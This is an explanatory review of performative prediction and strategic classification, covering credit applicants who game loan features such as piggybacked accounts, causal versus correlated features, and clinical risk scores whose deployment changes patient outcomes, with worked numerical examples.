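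Small random changes to a normal rule treat applicants more equally, but the university needs more applicants to get the same precision. In the test-score example, the standard error of the two-stage estimate is about 0.5/√T for a large number of applicants T, so 400 applicants give a standard error of 0.025. Preparing for the test is nine times as burdensome for applicants with a weight of 3 as for those with a weight of 1. With weights of 1.5 and 2.5, the ratio would fall to 2.8, but the university would need 1,600 applicants for the same standard error. Harris and colleagues accept that random rules may seem unfair and let the decision-maker choose how much variation is acceptable.

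A university can avoid new experiments by using records of past changes to its admissions rules. Harris and colleagues' method works on these records if the reasons for the changes were unrelated to applicants' backgrounds. A university would fail this condition if it reduced the weight on test scores because it was attracting more disadvantaged applicants.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, offer another method for a decision-maker that wants accurate predictions but can't deploy a series of models. When the graph is unknown, they use data from several existing environments to look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. These can include effects of the outcome, as long as applicants can't manipulate them. The university could choose a model that uses these features before anyone responds to it, but would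 have to assume that applicants' responses don't change the features' relation to the outcome.

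## Borrowers with unobserved causes of repayment: when both distributions shift

In the United States, "credit repair" companies charge $1,000 to $2,000 to make a loan applicant an authorised user of a stranger's old credit-card account with a good payment history. The account's record then appears in the applicant's own file, but the applicant gets no card and repays no more reliably than before. Kühne and colleagues describe this practice, known as piggybacking, and cite an estimate by Brevoort, Avery and Canner (2013) that adding one such account moves 28 per cent of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment.

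The same applicant may also pay down debt, which could make repayment more likely. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) puts both kinds of change into one graph, along with causes of repayment that the lender can't observe. The paper aims to predict outcomes accurately rather than improve them, since any change in outcomes, for better or worse, can make a prediction wrong.

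### One graph and three views of it

The graph divides the recorded features into two groups. Causal features, X_c, affect repayment. Correlated features, X_r, don't affect repayment but are correlated with its unobserved causes, U. The outcome is Y = g(X_c, U), where g is an unknown function. Applicants can change X_c and X_r but not U.

| View | Graph | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | X_c → Y ← U, with X_r correlated with U | nothing |
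| Lender's view | X_c → Y, with X_r correlated with Y | U |
| Applicants' view | X_c → Ŷ ← X_r | U and Y |

The lender finds X_r useful because it carries information about repayment that X_c lacks. Applicants want a positive prediction Ŷ, so they change whichever of the two groups of features is easier to change. Horowitz and Rosenfeld leave open why X_r and U are correlated. U may affect X_r, or the two may share a cause.

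### How gaming changes P(Y|X) without touching Y

Suppose half of all applicants have a shared account on file and 80 per cent of them repay, while 40 per cent of the rest do. The account has no effect on repayment. The hidden cause is a secure job. Among people with an account, 75 per cent have a secure job, compared with 25 per cent of people without an account. Everyone with a secure job repays, as do 20 per cent of those without one.

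The lender deploys a model that rewards shared accounts, and half of the people without one rent one. Their jobs stay the same, so they still repay with probability 0.4. Among everyone who now shows an account, two thirds had it already and one third are newcomers, so the repayment rate is

$$\tfrac23\times 0.8+\tfrac13\times 0.4=0.667$$

The overall repayment rate is still 0.6. Nothing has affected Y, yet P(Y|X) has changed. The graph with the deployment node shows why. Writing X_r′ for the feature after deployment, and taking U to be a cause of X_r, the relevant path is

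$$h\to X_r'\leftarrow X_r\leftarrow U\to Y$$

As in the original model of strategic classification, the lender sees only the altered feature, which is a collider. Here, conditioning on it links the deployment to the hidden cause. The share of people with an account who have a secure job falls from 75 per cent before deployment to 58 per cent afterwards.

Lemma 1 in Horowitz and Rosenfeld gives the general formula when a model uses only correlated features. Δ_h⁻¹(x′) is the set of original features from which a best response to h leads to x′:

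$$p_{D(h)}(y\mid x')=\int_{x\in\Delta_h^{-1}(x')}\frac{p(x)}{p_{D(h)}(x')}\;p(y\mid x)\,dx$$

The new repayment rate at x′ is an average of the old rates, weighted by the share of people at x′ who came from each old set of features. In the example, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. A lender that knows the old distribution and how people respond can calculate the new rate before anyone repays or defaults. But the lender can't use new data, however much it collects, to distinguish the newcomers from the people who were already at x′, because both groups have the same features. The lemma assumes that everyone with the same features responds alike. If only some respond, the weights change, and the result requires the responders to be typical of people with their old features.

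### Causal features, with and without a hidden link

Now let the feature be low debt, which does make repayment more likely, and let it be independent of the hidden causes. The old records are the same as before, with repayment rates of 0.8 and 0.4. The people who acquire the feature now repay at 0.8 like everyone else who has it, and overall repayment rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Lemma 2 states this for any model that uses only causal features, provided that X_c and U are independent:

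$$P_{D(h)}(Y=y\mid X_c=x_c)=\int_{u:\,g(x_c,u)=y}p(u)\,du$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain h, so deployment causes only a covariate shift, the case for which the bounds for loan applicants hold.

But low debt and secure jobs probably go together. Suppose that 75 per cent of people with low debt and 25 per cent of the rest have a secure job, and that the chance of repaying is 0.3, plus 0.2 for low debt and 0.4 for a secure job. This too gives repayment rates of 0.8 and 0.4 in the old records. However, paying down debt adds only 0.2 to the 0.4, so people who do it repay at a rate of 0.6.

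| The feature | Repayment among newcomers | Among all who show the feature | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| is only correlated with a hidden cause | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| affects repayment, independent of hidden causes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| affects repayment and is linked to a hidden cause | 0.6 | 0.733 | 0.65 |

The last row mixes gaming and improvement within a single feature. Using only causal features is therefore not enough to keep P(Y|X) fixed. Recording job security would help, because the chance of repaying at any given level of debt and job security stays the same when people pay down debt.

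Even when X_c and U are independent, P(Y|X_c) can change if the model also uses X_r. An applicant with a shared account needs to pay down less debt to get approved than one without, so how much debt applicants pay down depends on X_r, which carries information about U.

Lemma 3 covers models that use all features. It multiplies p(u) in the last formula by a factor

$$\nu_h(u;x')=\frac{p_{D(h)}(u\mid x')}{p(u)}$$

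which measures how over-represented a hidden value u is among people who show x′. Horowitz and Rosenfeld say that covariate shift approximately holds when this factor is close to 1 for every u. This is right when features and hidden causes were independent to begin with, but not in general. In the shared-account example, half of all applicants have secure jobs, so the factor for a secure job among account holders is 1.5 before deployment and 1.17 afterwards. It moves closer to 1 while the repayment rate moves away from its old value. P(Y|X) stays fixed if the factor keeps its old value, whatever that was.

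A change in a causal feature also has to last. Some car insurers set premiums by monitoring drivers for a limited period. Kühne and colleagues cite a study by Lee, Li and Liu which found that drivers behave differently during that period, and that this makes the insurer's predictions worse.

### Learning when applicants overwrite the evidence

To choose an accurate model, the lender needs to predict both how applicants will change their features and what their outcomes will then be. Horowitz and Rosenfeld assume that it knows the costs of changing features and which features are causal. It doesn't know g and never sees U. Their algorithm, CSERM, works as follows:

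1. Train a model ĝ(X_c, X_r) on the old records to predict repayment. The original X_r serves as a substitute for U.
2. For a candidate h, compute each applicant's best response. If an applicant moves, predict the new outcome from their new causal features and their original correlated ones. If they don't move, keep the recorded outcome.
3. Choose the h that makes the fewest mistakes on these responses and outcomes, using a smooth approximation of the number of mistakes.
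4. Deploy h and collect new records. These contain the altered X_r, which says less about U, so estimate the original by averaging over all starting points from which applicants would have moved to the recorded features. A density model of the old records supplies the weights.
5. Add the corrected records to the training data and repeat.

Step 2 treats an applicant who pays down debt and rents an account as someone with low debt and no account. An optional term in step 3 rewards models that lead applicants into regions with few past records, where ĝ is least reliable. The term's weight shrinks over the rounds, so the lender explores early and later uses what it has learned.

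Step 1 is the weak point when causal features are linked to hidden causes. In the last row of the table above, with debt as the only recorded feature, ĝ would learn from the old records that people with low debt repay at 0.8 and would predict this for newcomers, who actually repay at 0.6. New records lower the estimate, but only towards the average of 0.733. The graph allows for such links, but the algorithm corrects for them only to the extent that U can be inferred from X_r.

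### Experiments with simulated responses

Horowitz and Rosenfeld first tried CSERM on three artificial problems with one causal and one correlated feature. They compared it with an ordinary linear classifier and with a gaming-only classifier, whose training accounts for anticipated responses but holds outcomes fixed.

In one problem, most people start in a region where good and bad outcomes are mixed. The ordinary classifier was right 54 per cent of the time and the gaming-only classifier 80 per cent. CSERM reached 89 per cent by drawing people into a region where outcomes are mostly good. This is better than the 80 per cent an ordinary classifier achieves when nobody responds.

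In another problem, people have good outcomes only near their starting point, much as an applicant who spends all their savings paying off debt may become a worse risk. The best model uses only the correlated feature, because people can change it without harming their outcome. Both comparison classifiers reached 50 per cent accuracy, while CSERM found the best model after some rounds. In the third problem, no straight line separates the good cases from the bad ones. CSERM with exploration moved one group of bad cases into a good region, so that a line could separate the rest, and reached 100 per cent accuracy. Without exploration, it did not improve.

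The real-data experiments used credit-card transactions and the 7,076 spam records that Hardt and colleagues also used. Each run had 1,000 unaltered training records and ten rounds of 200 altered ones.

| Method | Card fraud, accuracy (%) | Spam, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CSERM with exploration | 87.8 | 92.7 |
| CSERM without exploration | 86.6 | 92.4 |
| gaming-only classifier | 78.4 | 84.0 |
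| ordinary classifier, retrained each round on the latest data | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| ordinary classifier, trained once | 66.7 | 75.4 |
| ordinary classifier if nobody responds | 77.5 | 91.2 |

On the spam data, the gaming-only classifier moved 7.2 per cent of people from good outcomes to bad ones. The researchers had given one causal feature an effect that reverses beyond a certain level, and this classifier kept rewarding increases past that level. Its estimate of its own accuracy was 91.2 per cent. On the fraud data, CSERM with exploration improved outcomes by a net 12.2 percentage points but required a lot of effort from people. Their average benefit after subtracting that effort, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.65, compared with −0.16 under the gaming-only classifier and 0.25 under the ordinary classifier trained once.

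These gains depend on how easily people can change their features. When the cost of changing them was four times as high, CSERM's lead over the gaming-only classifier shrank from 9.4 points to 1.6 on fraud and from 8.7 to 0.2 on spam. The experiments also simulated people's best responses and generated outcomes from functions that had been fitted to the real labels and then modified. A fraudulent payment doesn't become honest when its features change, so the fraud data are best seen as a source of realistic feature values.

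The lender may be wrong about which features are causal. To test the effect of such errors, Horowitz and Rosenfeld gave CSERM the wrong type for random subsets of features. Accuracy fell slowly as the subsets grew. With every feature mislabelled, CSERM matched the gaming-only classifier on fraud and still beat it on spam. Dropping the same features reduced accuracy much more than mislabelling them.

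### When a causal model makes no mistakes

If using correlated features leads applicants to game them, a lender could ignore those features. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Günlük and colleagues prove that this is the best choice under some conditions. Their graph is X_c → Y ← U → X_r, and each applicant will spend up to a budget B to get approved.

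In their example, X_c is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Call it income, and let U again be a secure job, which half of the applicants have. People with secure jobs repay if X_c is at least −0.5, and the others repay if it is at least 0. Between −0.5 and 0, the ambiguous region, repayment depends on U. At first, a lender that approves everyone at 0 or above wrongly rejects the people in this region who have secure jobs. But if the budget B is at least 0.5, the lender makes no mistakes. Everyone in the ambiguous region raises their income to 0 and repays. Among people below −0.5, those who can reach 0 also do so and repay, and the lender correctly rejects the rest.

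The general theorem requires the ambiguous region to be bounded in this way. X_c and U must fully determine repayment, and the same directions of change in X_c must help everyone. There must also be a level of X_c at which everyone repays, whatever their U, and applicants must be able to reach it. The last two conditions are hard to believe for loans, since illness or divorce can lead to default at almost any income.

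With smaller budgets, keeping correlated features can reduce error. At B = 0.2, the income threshold misclassifies 7.5 per cent of applicants, while the best linear model that also uses X_r misclassifies 6.3 per cent. Góis and colleagues find that the best linear model switches abruptly to using income alone when B reaches 1/3.

### Whether applicants gain from a stricter lender

The zero-error threshold is stricter than the one a lender would get by fitting a model to old records. At B = 0.5, a lender using the model fitted to old records would approve 87 per cent of applicants, and 16 per cent of all applicants would get a loan and default. A lender using the zero-error threshold approves 75 per cent, and nobody defaults. Góis and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, applicants who care only about approval are worse off on average when a lender starts to anticipate their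 responses.

Default also hurts the borrower, for instance if they lose their home. Let L be this loss, and B the value of approval. On average, applicants then prefer the stricter lender if

$$L>\frac{\text{extra effort}+B\times\text{share who lose approval}}{\text{share who no longer default}}$$

In the example this is about 0.43, less than the 0.5 that approval is worth. So the stricter lender can be better for applicants on average even if a borrower who defaults is still slightly better off than one who never got the loan.

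The average does not show who is worse off as a result. In the example, about half of the people who lose approval would have repaid under the laxer model. They have secure jobs and incomes a little below −0.5, so the laxer model would have led them to raise their incomes to a level at which they repay. They cannot reach the stricter threshold, so their incomes stay the same and the lender counts them as correct rejections.

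### What ignoring correlated features costs

If chance affects repayment, or hidden causes matter at every income, no threshold removes the ambiguity. In that case, Góis and colleagues split a model's loss after deployment into three parts. Incomplete information error is the loss from not knowing U that remains even when the model makes the best possible use of its features. Transfer error is the additional loss from using outdated estimates. The third part is the loss due to chance. They measure loss by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

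The shared-account example shows how the parts trade off. A lender that ignores accounts has no other information about borrowers, so it predicts 0.6 for everyone.

| Lender | Incomplete information | Transfer | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores accounts | 0.423 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.673 |
| uses them, nobody has responded | 0.337 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.587 |
| uses them, half of those without one rent one | 0.395 | 0.037 | 0.250 | 0.682 |
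| uses them, everyone without one rents one | 0.423 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.778 |

Accounts are useful to the lender until nearly half of the people without an account rent one. If the lender re-estimated its model at that point, it would remove the transfer error and still do better than if it ignored accounts, but the new model would also reward renting.

Góis and colleagues prove that the loss of a causal model has an upper limit, while the loss of a model that uses correlated features has none. This is less serious than it sounds, because the share of wrong decisions still can't exceed 100 per cent. The loss is cross-entropy, which goes to infinity when a model is almost certain and wrong. That happens if the lender approves only applicants whom it considers nearly sure to repay, and some of them gamed the model to look that safe. The guarantee for causal models also relies on a graph in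 which X_c and U are independent. In the earlier example where low debt goes with secure jobs, a model that uses only debt would have transfer error too, because it would predict 0.8 when the rate had fallen to 0.733.

The idea that restricting a model to stable features may discard predictive information comes from *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2018), as Góis and colleagues acknowledge. In Góis and colleagues' simulations, whether stability or predictive information mattered more depended on how easy each feature was to change. The model that used both the causal and the correlated feature did far worse than the causal model when the correlated feature was much easier to change, but slightly better when the causal feature was much easier to change.

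The strongest evidence against dropping non-causal features comes from real data without strategic responses. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they identified the features that affect the outcome, trained models in some domains and tested them in others. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the original domains and in new ones. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal-feature models in new domains.

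*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relation between several of the chosen causal features and the outcome changed from one domain to another, while some non-causal features were stable. On this view, the results show that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these data. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it helps a lender little, because the lender has to pick causal features with the same imperfect knowledge. The more important limitation for lending is that nobody in these data was changing features to win a decision, and a non-causal feature that is stable across regions can still lose its predictive value once people have a reason to fake it.

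The fraud and spam experiments do include such responses, but they are simulated. Horowitz and Rosenfeld retrained an ordinary classifier on all past data, once with every feature and once with only the causal ones. Leaving out the correlated features reduced accuracy from 71.6 to 63.6 per cent on fraud and made almost no difference on spam (78.7 and 79.1 per cent). CSERM, which used every feature and anticipated responses, was far more accurate than both versions, neither of which anticipated them.

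Real lenders have faced the same choice over piggybacking. FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. US rules require lenders to consider accounts that spouses share, and credit files don't show which authorised users are spouses. After warnings that the change might be illegal, FICO gave the accounts less weight instead. Brevoort, Avery and Canner, whom Kühne and colleagues cite, found that leaving the accounts out made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own.

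### Choosing features when the other side picks the intervention

Correlated features cause trouble only if applicants can change them. This is easy to overlook, as in the semi-synthetic loan data of Góis and colleagues, where simulated applicants alter both income, the causal feature, and age, the correlated one. Real applicants can't change their age, so they couldn't use it to game a model.

Kühne and colleagues build their theory around this distinction. In a *prediction-intervention game*, a leader publishes a model, and a follower then changes how certain features arise. The leader knows which features the follower can change but may not know the follower's costs or aims, whereas CSERM requires knowing the costs. The follower can affect the outcome only through the features.

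They recommend a set of features called the *stable blanket*. It contains the direct causes of Y, certain direct effects of Y, and the other direct causes of those effects. The direct effects it excludes are those that the follower can change and those downstream of another effect of Y that the follower can change. The relation between Y and the stable blanket is the same under every intervention that the game allows. The stable blanket includes all the direct causes and usually other features, so its predictions are at least as good as those from the causes alone, whichever intervention the follower picks.

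This doesn't settle which model is best for the leader, because the follower's choice depends on the model. A better model may lead the follower to pick an intervention that makes the outcome harder to predict. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which this happens and the direct causes do better, with a mean squared error of 2/9 compared with 1/4 for the stable blanket. They also prove that this can't happen with two common kinds of follower. One wants to make the leader's predictions as bad as possible. The other, like the applicants in strategic classification, wants a favourable prediction at a low cost.

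The stable blanket can also leave out features that would reduce the worst-case error. Suppose applicants choose between two credit bureaus, and reliable and unreliable borrowers may choose differently. One bureau's report on whether a person is reliable is always right, and the other's is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The report is downstream of a choice that depends on reliability, so the stable blanket excludes it. If half of all applicants are reliable and there are no other features, a lender using the stable blanket predicts 0.5 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 0.25. By using the reports, the lender could keep the error at 0.09 or below, whatever applicants choose. Kühne and colleagues show that no model beats the stable blanket in the worst case if the follower can make all the excluded features useless, but the applicants, who are the follower here, can't make the reports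 useless.

In their simulations, a model that used every variable did well against weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the follower gained freedom. Using the stable blanket gave a steadier error than that model, and a lower error than using the direct causes alone. They also played the game on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and several sensors. The leader predicted a yes-or-no outcome derived from one infrared sensor, and a computer-controlled follower could interfere with two of the others. The known parts of the device's causal graph suggested using only the light source's settings. Adding two sensors that the follower couldn't touch improved the predictions, probably because something unrecorded, such as background light, affects all the sensors. A loan file may contain similar entries. For example, the age of an applicant's own oldest account can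 carry information about hidden causes of repayment, and no company can sell it.

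## Clinical risk scores: predictions that change the outcome

Deploying a clinical risk score affects patients because doctors read it before choosing a treatment, even though patients rarely change their test results to get a better score. Fybish and Susnjak give two examples. If a model predicts that a patient will have to return to hospital soon after discharge, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return. If a model predicts that a patient will almost certainly die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death.

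### The arrow from prediction to outcome

The graph has the same form as the one that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use for a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk. With the deployment node added, it is

$$h\to\hat Y\to Y,\qquad X\to\hat Y,\qquad X\to Y$$

In a hospital, X is what staff record before the prediction, such as age and blood pressure. Ŷ is the predicted risk of death, and Y is whether the patient dies. The prediction usually affects the outcome through a treatment T, so the arrow Ŷ → Y becomes Ŷ → T → Y.

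No arrow leads from h to X, so replacing the model doesn't change which patients arrive or how ill they are. It can change P(Y|X), which is a concept shift, because conditioning on X leaves the path h → Ŷ → Y open.

A hospital that learns P(Y|X) from old records ignores this arrow. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' linear example, in which the outcome contains a term α times the prediction, shows how much this costs. Let h₁ be the model in use when the hospital collected its records and h₂ the model in use later. The best predictor of Y from X on the old records then suffers an extra loss ΔR, with

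$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2\;\le\;\Delta R\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2,\qquad d^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(h_1(X)-h_2(X))^2\big]$$

Here μ and γ are lower and upper limits on how sharply the loss function curves. For squared error both equal 2, which gives the same α²d² as in the lending case.

Suppose every 10 percentage points of predicted risk lead doctors to give care that lowers actual risk by 4 points. Then α is −0.4. The paper assumes a positive α, but the extra loss depends only on α². If the two models' predictions typically differ by 20 points, the extra loss is 0.16 × 0.04 = 0.0064, which corresponds to a typical error of 8 points. Halving the effect of predictions would cut this extra loss to a quarter. It is zero only if predictions have no effect or both models give every patient the same prediction.

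### Why past records can hide the effect

The hospital could record its predictions and learn how the outcome depends on X and Ŷ together. As with interest rates, this fails in general if Ŷ is a fixed function of X. Suppose x measures how ill a patient is, from 0 to 1, and the old model predicts a risk of 0.5x. Three different explanations then fit the same records:

| Risk of death | With the old model, ŷ = 0.5x | With a new model, ŷ = x |
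|---|---|---|
| 0.6x − 0.4ŷ (high predictions lead to helpful care) | 0.4x | 0.2x |
| 0.4x (predictions have no effect) | 0.4x | 0.4x |
| 0.8ŷ (high predictions cause deaths) | 0.4x | 0.8x |

More patients would not help, because every patient with the same x has the same ŷ.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues demonstrated the problem in simulations based on US census data. They trained a linear regression on both the features and a deterministic linear model's predictions. The regression attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, as in the last row, and its error under a new model was high no matter how weak the simulated effect was. A regression that used only the features did better.

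They prove that any one of three conditions makes the effect recoverable:

- **Random predictions.** If similar patients receive different predictions, the hospital can compare their outcomes. It can then evaluate any new model whose prediction for each patient is one that the old model could also have produced.
- **A model more complex than the direct effect of X.** Suppose the old model predicts 0.5x² and the first explanation in the table is true. The observed risk is then 0.6x − 0.2x². If illness by itself raises risk in a straight line, the curve must come from the predictions, whose effect is −0.2/0.5 = −0.4.
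- **Discrete predictions.** If the model only sounds an alarm or stays silent, patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike. A jump in outcomes at the threshold then reveals the effect of the alarm.

The last two conditions also require that the effect of the prediction not depend on the features. This assumption is doubtful in medicine, where a drug may help very ill patients more than mildly ill ones. Without it, the comparison at the threshold is still informative, but only about patients near the threshold. The condition on complexity is harder to defend, since the direct effect of illness may itself be nonlinear.

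In the simulations, under each condition, a model that used recorded predictions matched one trained directly on data from the new deployment. Even a little noise in the predictions was enough. The researchers chose the form of the effect and used up to 200,000 records, so results in a hospital are likely to be less clear. They recommend changing a model gradually, because conclusions about a very different model depend more on the assumptions.

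Some randomness arises without anyone adding it. A blood test with a known measurement error gives equally ill patients different readings, and therefore different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that such errors can also reveal the effect of predictions on outcomes, although ordinary supervised learning does not use them.

The graph also treats each patient separately. But if one patient gets the last intensive-care bed because of a high predicted risk, that changes the outcome of another patient who needed the bed. In that case, changing one patient's prediction doesn't show what would happen if the hospital deployed a new model for everyone.

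Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for the arrow before training a model at all. Their method assigns people predictions at random and compares the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, the estimated number of people needed in each group is

$$N=3.84\cdot\frac{2s-s^2}{2(p_0-p_1)^2},\qquad s=p_0+p_1$$

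The formula gives about 144 people per group for detecting a difference between 30 and 20 per cent, and about 3,950 for 30 and 28 per cent. These numbers are too low for planning a study, because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the cut-off for significance. A study of this size would miss the effect about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many people.

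The test compares averages, so it would also miss a treatment that helps some patients and harms others equally. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried it mainly on public data sets with simulated effects added. They acknowledge that data from random predictions may be unethical to obtain. In a hospital, such predictions could lead doctors to withhold treatment from patients who need it.

### An alarm that retraining switches off

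In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) add a deployment indicator to the graph to show whether the prediction reaches the people who act on it. When the indicator is off, a hospital may still calculate Ŷ, but the graph has no arrow from Ŷ to the outcome. The deployment node therefore represents both whether a model is in use and which one.

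Their main example is an alarm. Each patient has one feature X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and without treatment the probability of a bad outcome is

$$\sigma(X-\tfrac12)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-1/2)}}$$

The risk of the bad outcome rises from 38 per cent at X = 0 to 62 per cent at X = 1. If the model predicts a risk above one half, doctors give a treatment that always prevents the outcome.

| Period | Model in use | Patients treated | Rate of bad outcomes |
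|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0.50 |
| 2 | trained on period 1 | those with X above 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 3 | retrained on period 2 | none | 0.50 |

In the second period, only patients with X below 0.5 can have a bad outcome, so the rate is

$$\int_0^{1/2}\sigma(x-\tfrac12)\,dx=\ln 2-\ln\big(1+e^{-1/2}\big)\approx 0.22$$

(The paper prints 1/33 for this rate, which doesn't follow from its equations. The authors may have used a steeper risk curve for their figures.)

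The data from period 2 contain no bad outcomes among patients with X above 0.5. A model retrained on these data predicts low risk for those patients, so it flags nobody, and doctors treat nobody in period 3. If the hospital retrained again on the data from period 3, it would get the original model back. The rate of bad outcomes would then alternate between the same two values for as long as the hospital kept retraining this way.

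Boeken and colleagues define two quantities for judging such changes. Write E₀[Y] for the average outcome with no model deployed and E_h[Y] for the average with h deployed:

$$\text{deployment effect: } \tau(h)=\mathbb{E}_h[Y]-\mathbb{E}_0[Y]\qquad\quad \text{retraining effect: } \rho(h',h)=\mathbb{E}_{h'}[Y]-\mathbb{E}_h[Y]$$

In the example, the deployment effect is −0.28 and the retraining effect is +0.28. The paper also defines performative bias as the change that deployment causes in the average outcome at given features, or E_h[Y|X] − E₀[Y|X]. For a patient with X = 0.9, the risk is 60 per cent without the alarm and zero with it, so the bias is −0.60.

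For an alarm, they recommend predicting the risk patients would face if no model were in use, E₀[Y|X], which they call the baseline predictor. If treatment brings a patient's risk to a known level, treating only the patients whose baseline risk is above that level gives the fewest bad outcomes with the fewest treatments. Minimising the performative risk is the wrong aim here because it rewards predictions that come true, whereas a useful alarm leads to treatment that prevents the outcome it predicted.

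Retraining can also make a harmful decision permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for rationing ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent. The model predicts 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, retraining lowers the prediction for these patients to zero. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no record of a transplant patient who benefited.

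Some of these patients would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes *transformative* prophecies, which change the outcome, from *operative* ones, which change only how it comes about. A doctor who withholds treatment sees the patient die in either case and can't learn from the death whether the treatment would have worked.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would slow the feedback loop, but it would leave few records of patients with poor predictions, and those whom doctors treated anyway may have been unusually strong in ways the data do not show.

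### When the hospital can correct for its own model

Boeken and colleagues prove that, without added assumptions, features X and outcomes Y collected under one deployment setting are not enough to work out the relation between them under another. The hospital needs a *domain pivot*, which is a set of variables, X together with some Z, such that once X and Z are known, whether a model was in use gives no further information about Y.

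If the prediction affects patients only through treatment, and nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and outcome, Z can be the treatment T. The baseline predictor is then

$$\mathbb{E}_0[Y\mid X]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_h[Y\mid X,T=t]\;P_0(T=t\mid X)$$

The first factor comes from outcomes observed while the model is in use. The second is how often doctors would choose each treatment without the model.

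In a hypothetical group of patients with the same recorded features, 50 per cent die without treatment and 20 per cent die with it. Without the alarm, doctors treat a fifth of them, and 44 per cent of the group die. With the alarm, doctors treat four fifths, and 26 per cent die. A naively retrained model would learn the 26 per cent risk. The correction weights the death rates with and without treatment by the old treatment rates, 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.50, and recovers 44 per cent.

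With the alarm still on, the hospital can learn how doctors would act without it by asking them to write down their intended treatment before they see the prediction. To estimate the effect of deployment in advance, the hospital can show the prediction to one doctor and record what that doctor would prescribe, while another doctor who hasn't seen it treats the patient.

This correction fails if doctors consider something the hospital doesn't record. If they treat the frailest patients first, treated and untreated patients with the same X differ in frailty, so frailty has to be part of Z. Before deployment, the hospital can't test whether it has found a valid pivot, because it has no outcomes from patients whose doctors saw the predictions.

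Correction also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of features and treatment in the setting of interest must also occur in the data with outcomes. The three-period example violates this. In period 2, doctors always obey the alarm and treat every patient with X above 0.5, so no data show what happens to such patients without treatment. Boeken and colleagues still recover the original risk curve, but only by fitting a logistic curve to the other patients and extending it. In period 1 nobody receives treatment, so an estimate of the deployment effect must get the benefit of treatment from another source.

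### When a rising AUC means harm

Hospitals often judge a deployed model by its discrimination, or how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the AUC can rise because a model is harming patients. (They released a preprint in 2023.) In their hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best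 predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours do worse, so they lose it. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and continues to treat those who don't.

Suppose half of the patients have each kind of tumour, with these survival rates:

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
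| Before: everyone receives radiotherapy | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours do | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

Tumour growth has become a better predictor of survival because the patients who were already expected to do badly now do worse.

A beneficial model can lower its own AUC. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack and half have a 10 per cent risk. The clinic starts giving the high-risk patients medication, which lowers their risk to 20 per cent. Heart attacks fall from 25 to 15 per cent of all patients, but the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60. A clinic that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model.

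van Amsterdam and colleagues set out when a change in AUC means harm. In every case, doctors treat patients whose predicted probability of Y = 1 is above a threshold.

| Y = 1 means | Before deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| a good outcome, such as survival | everyone received treatment | harmful | beneficial |
| a good outcome | nobody did | beneficial | harmful |
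| a bad outcome, such as a heart attack | everyone did | beneficial | harmful |
| a bad outcome | nobody did | harmful | beneficial |

The table assumes that doctors treated everyone or no one before deployment, that they afterwards treat one of two groups defined by a single yes-or-no feature, and that the share of patients in each group stays the same. Only one group's treatment therefore changes, and the AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart. The previous policy shows which group's treatment changed, and so whether the gap grew because one group got better or because the other got worse.

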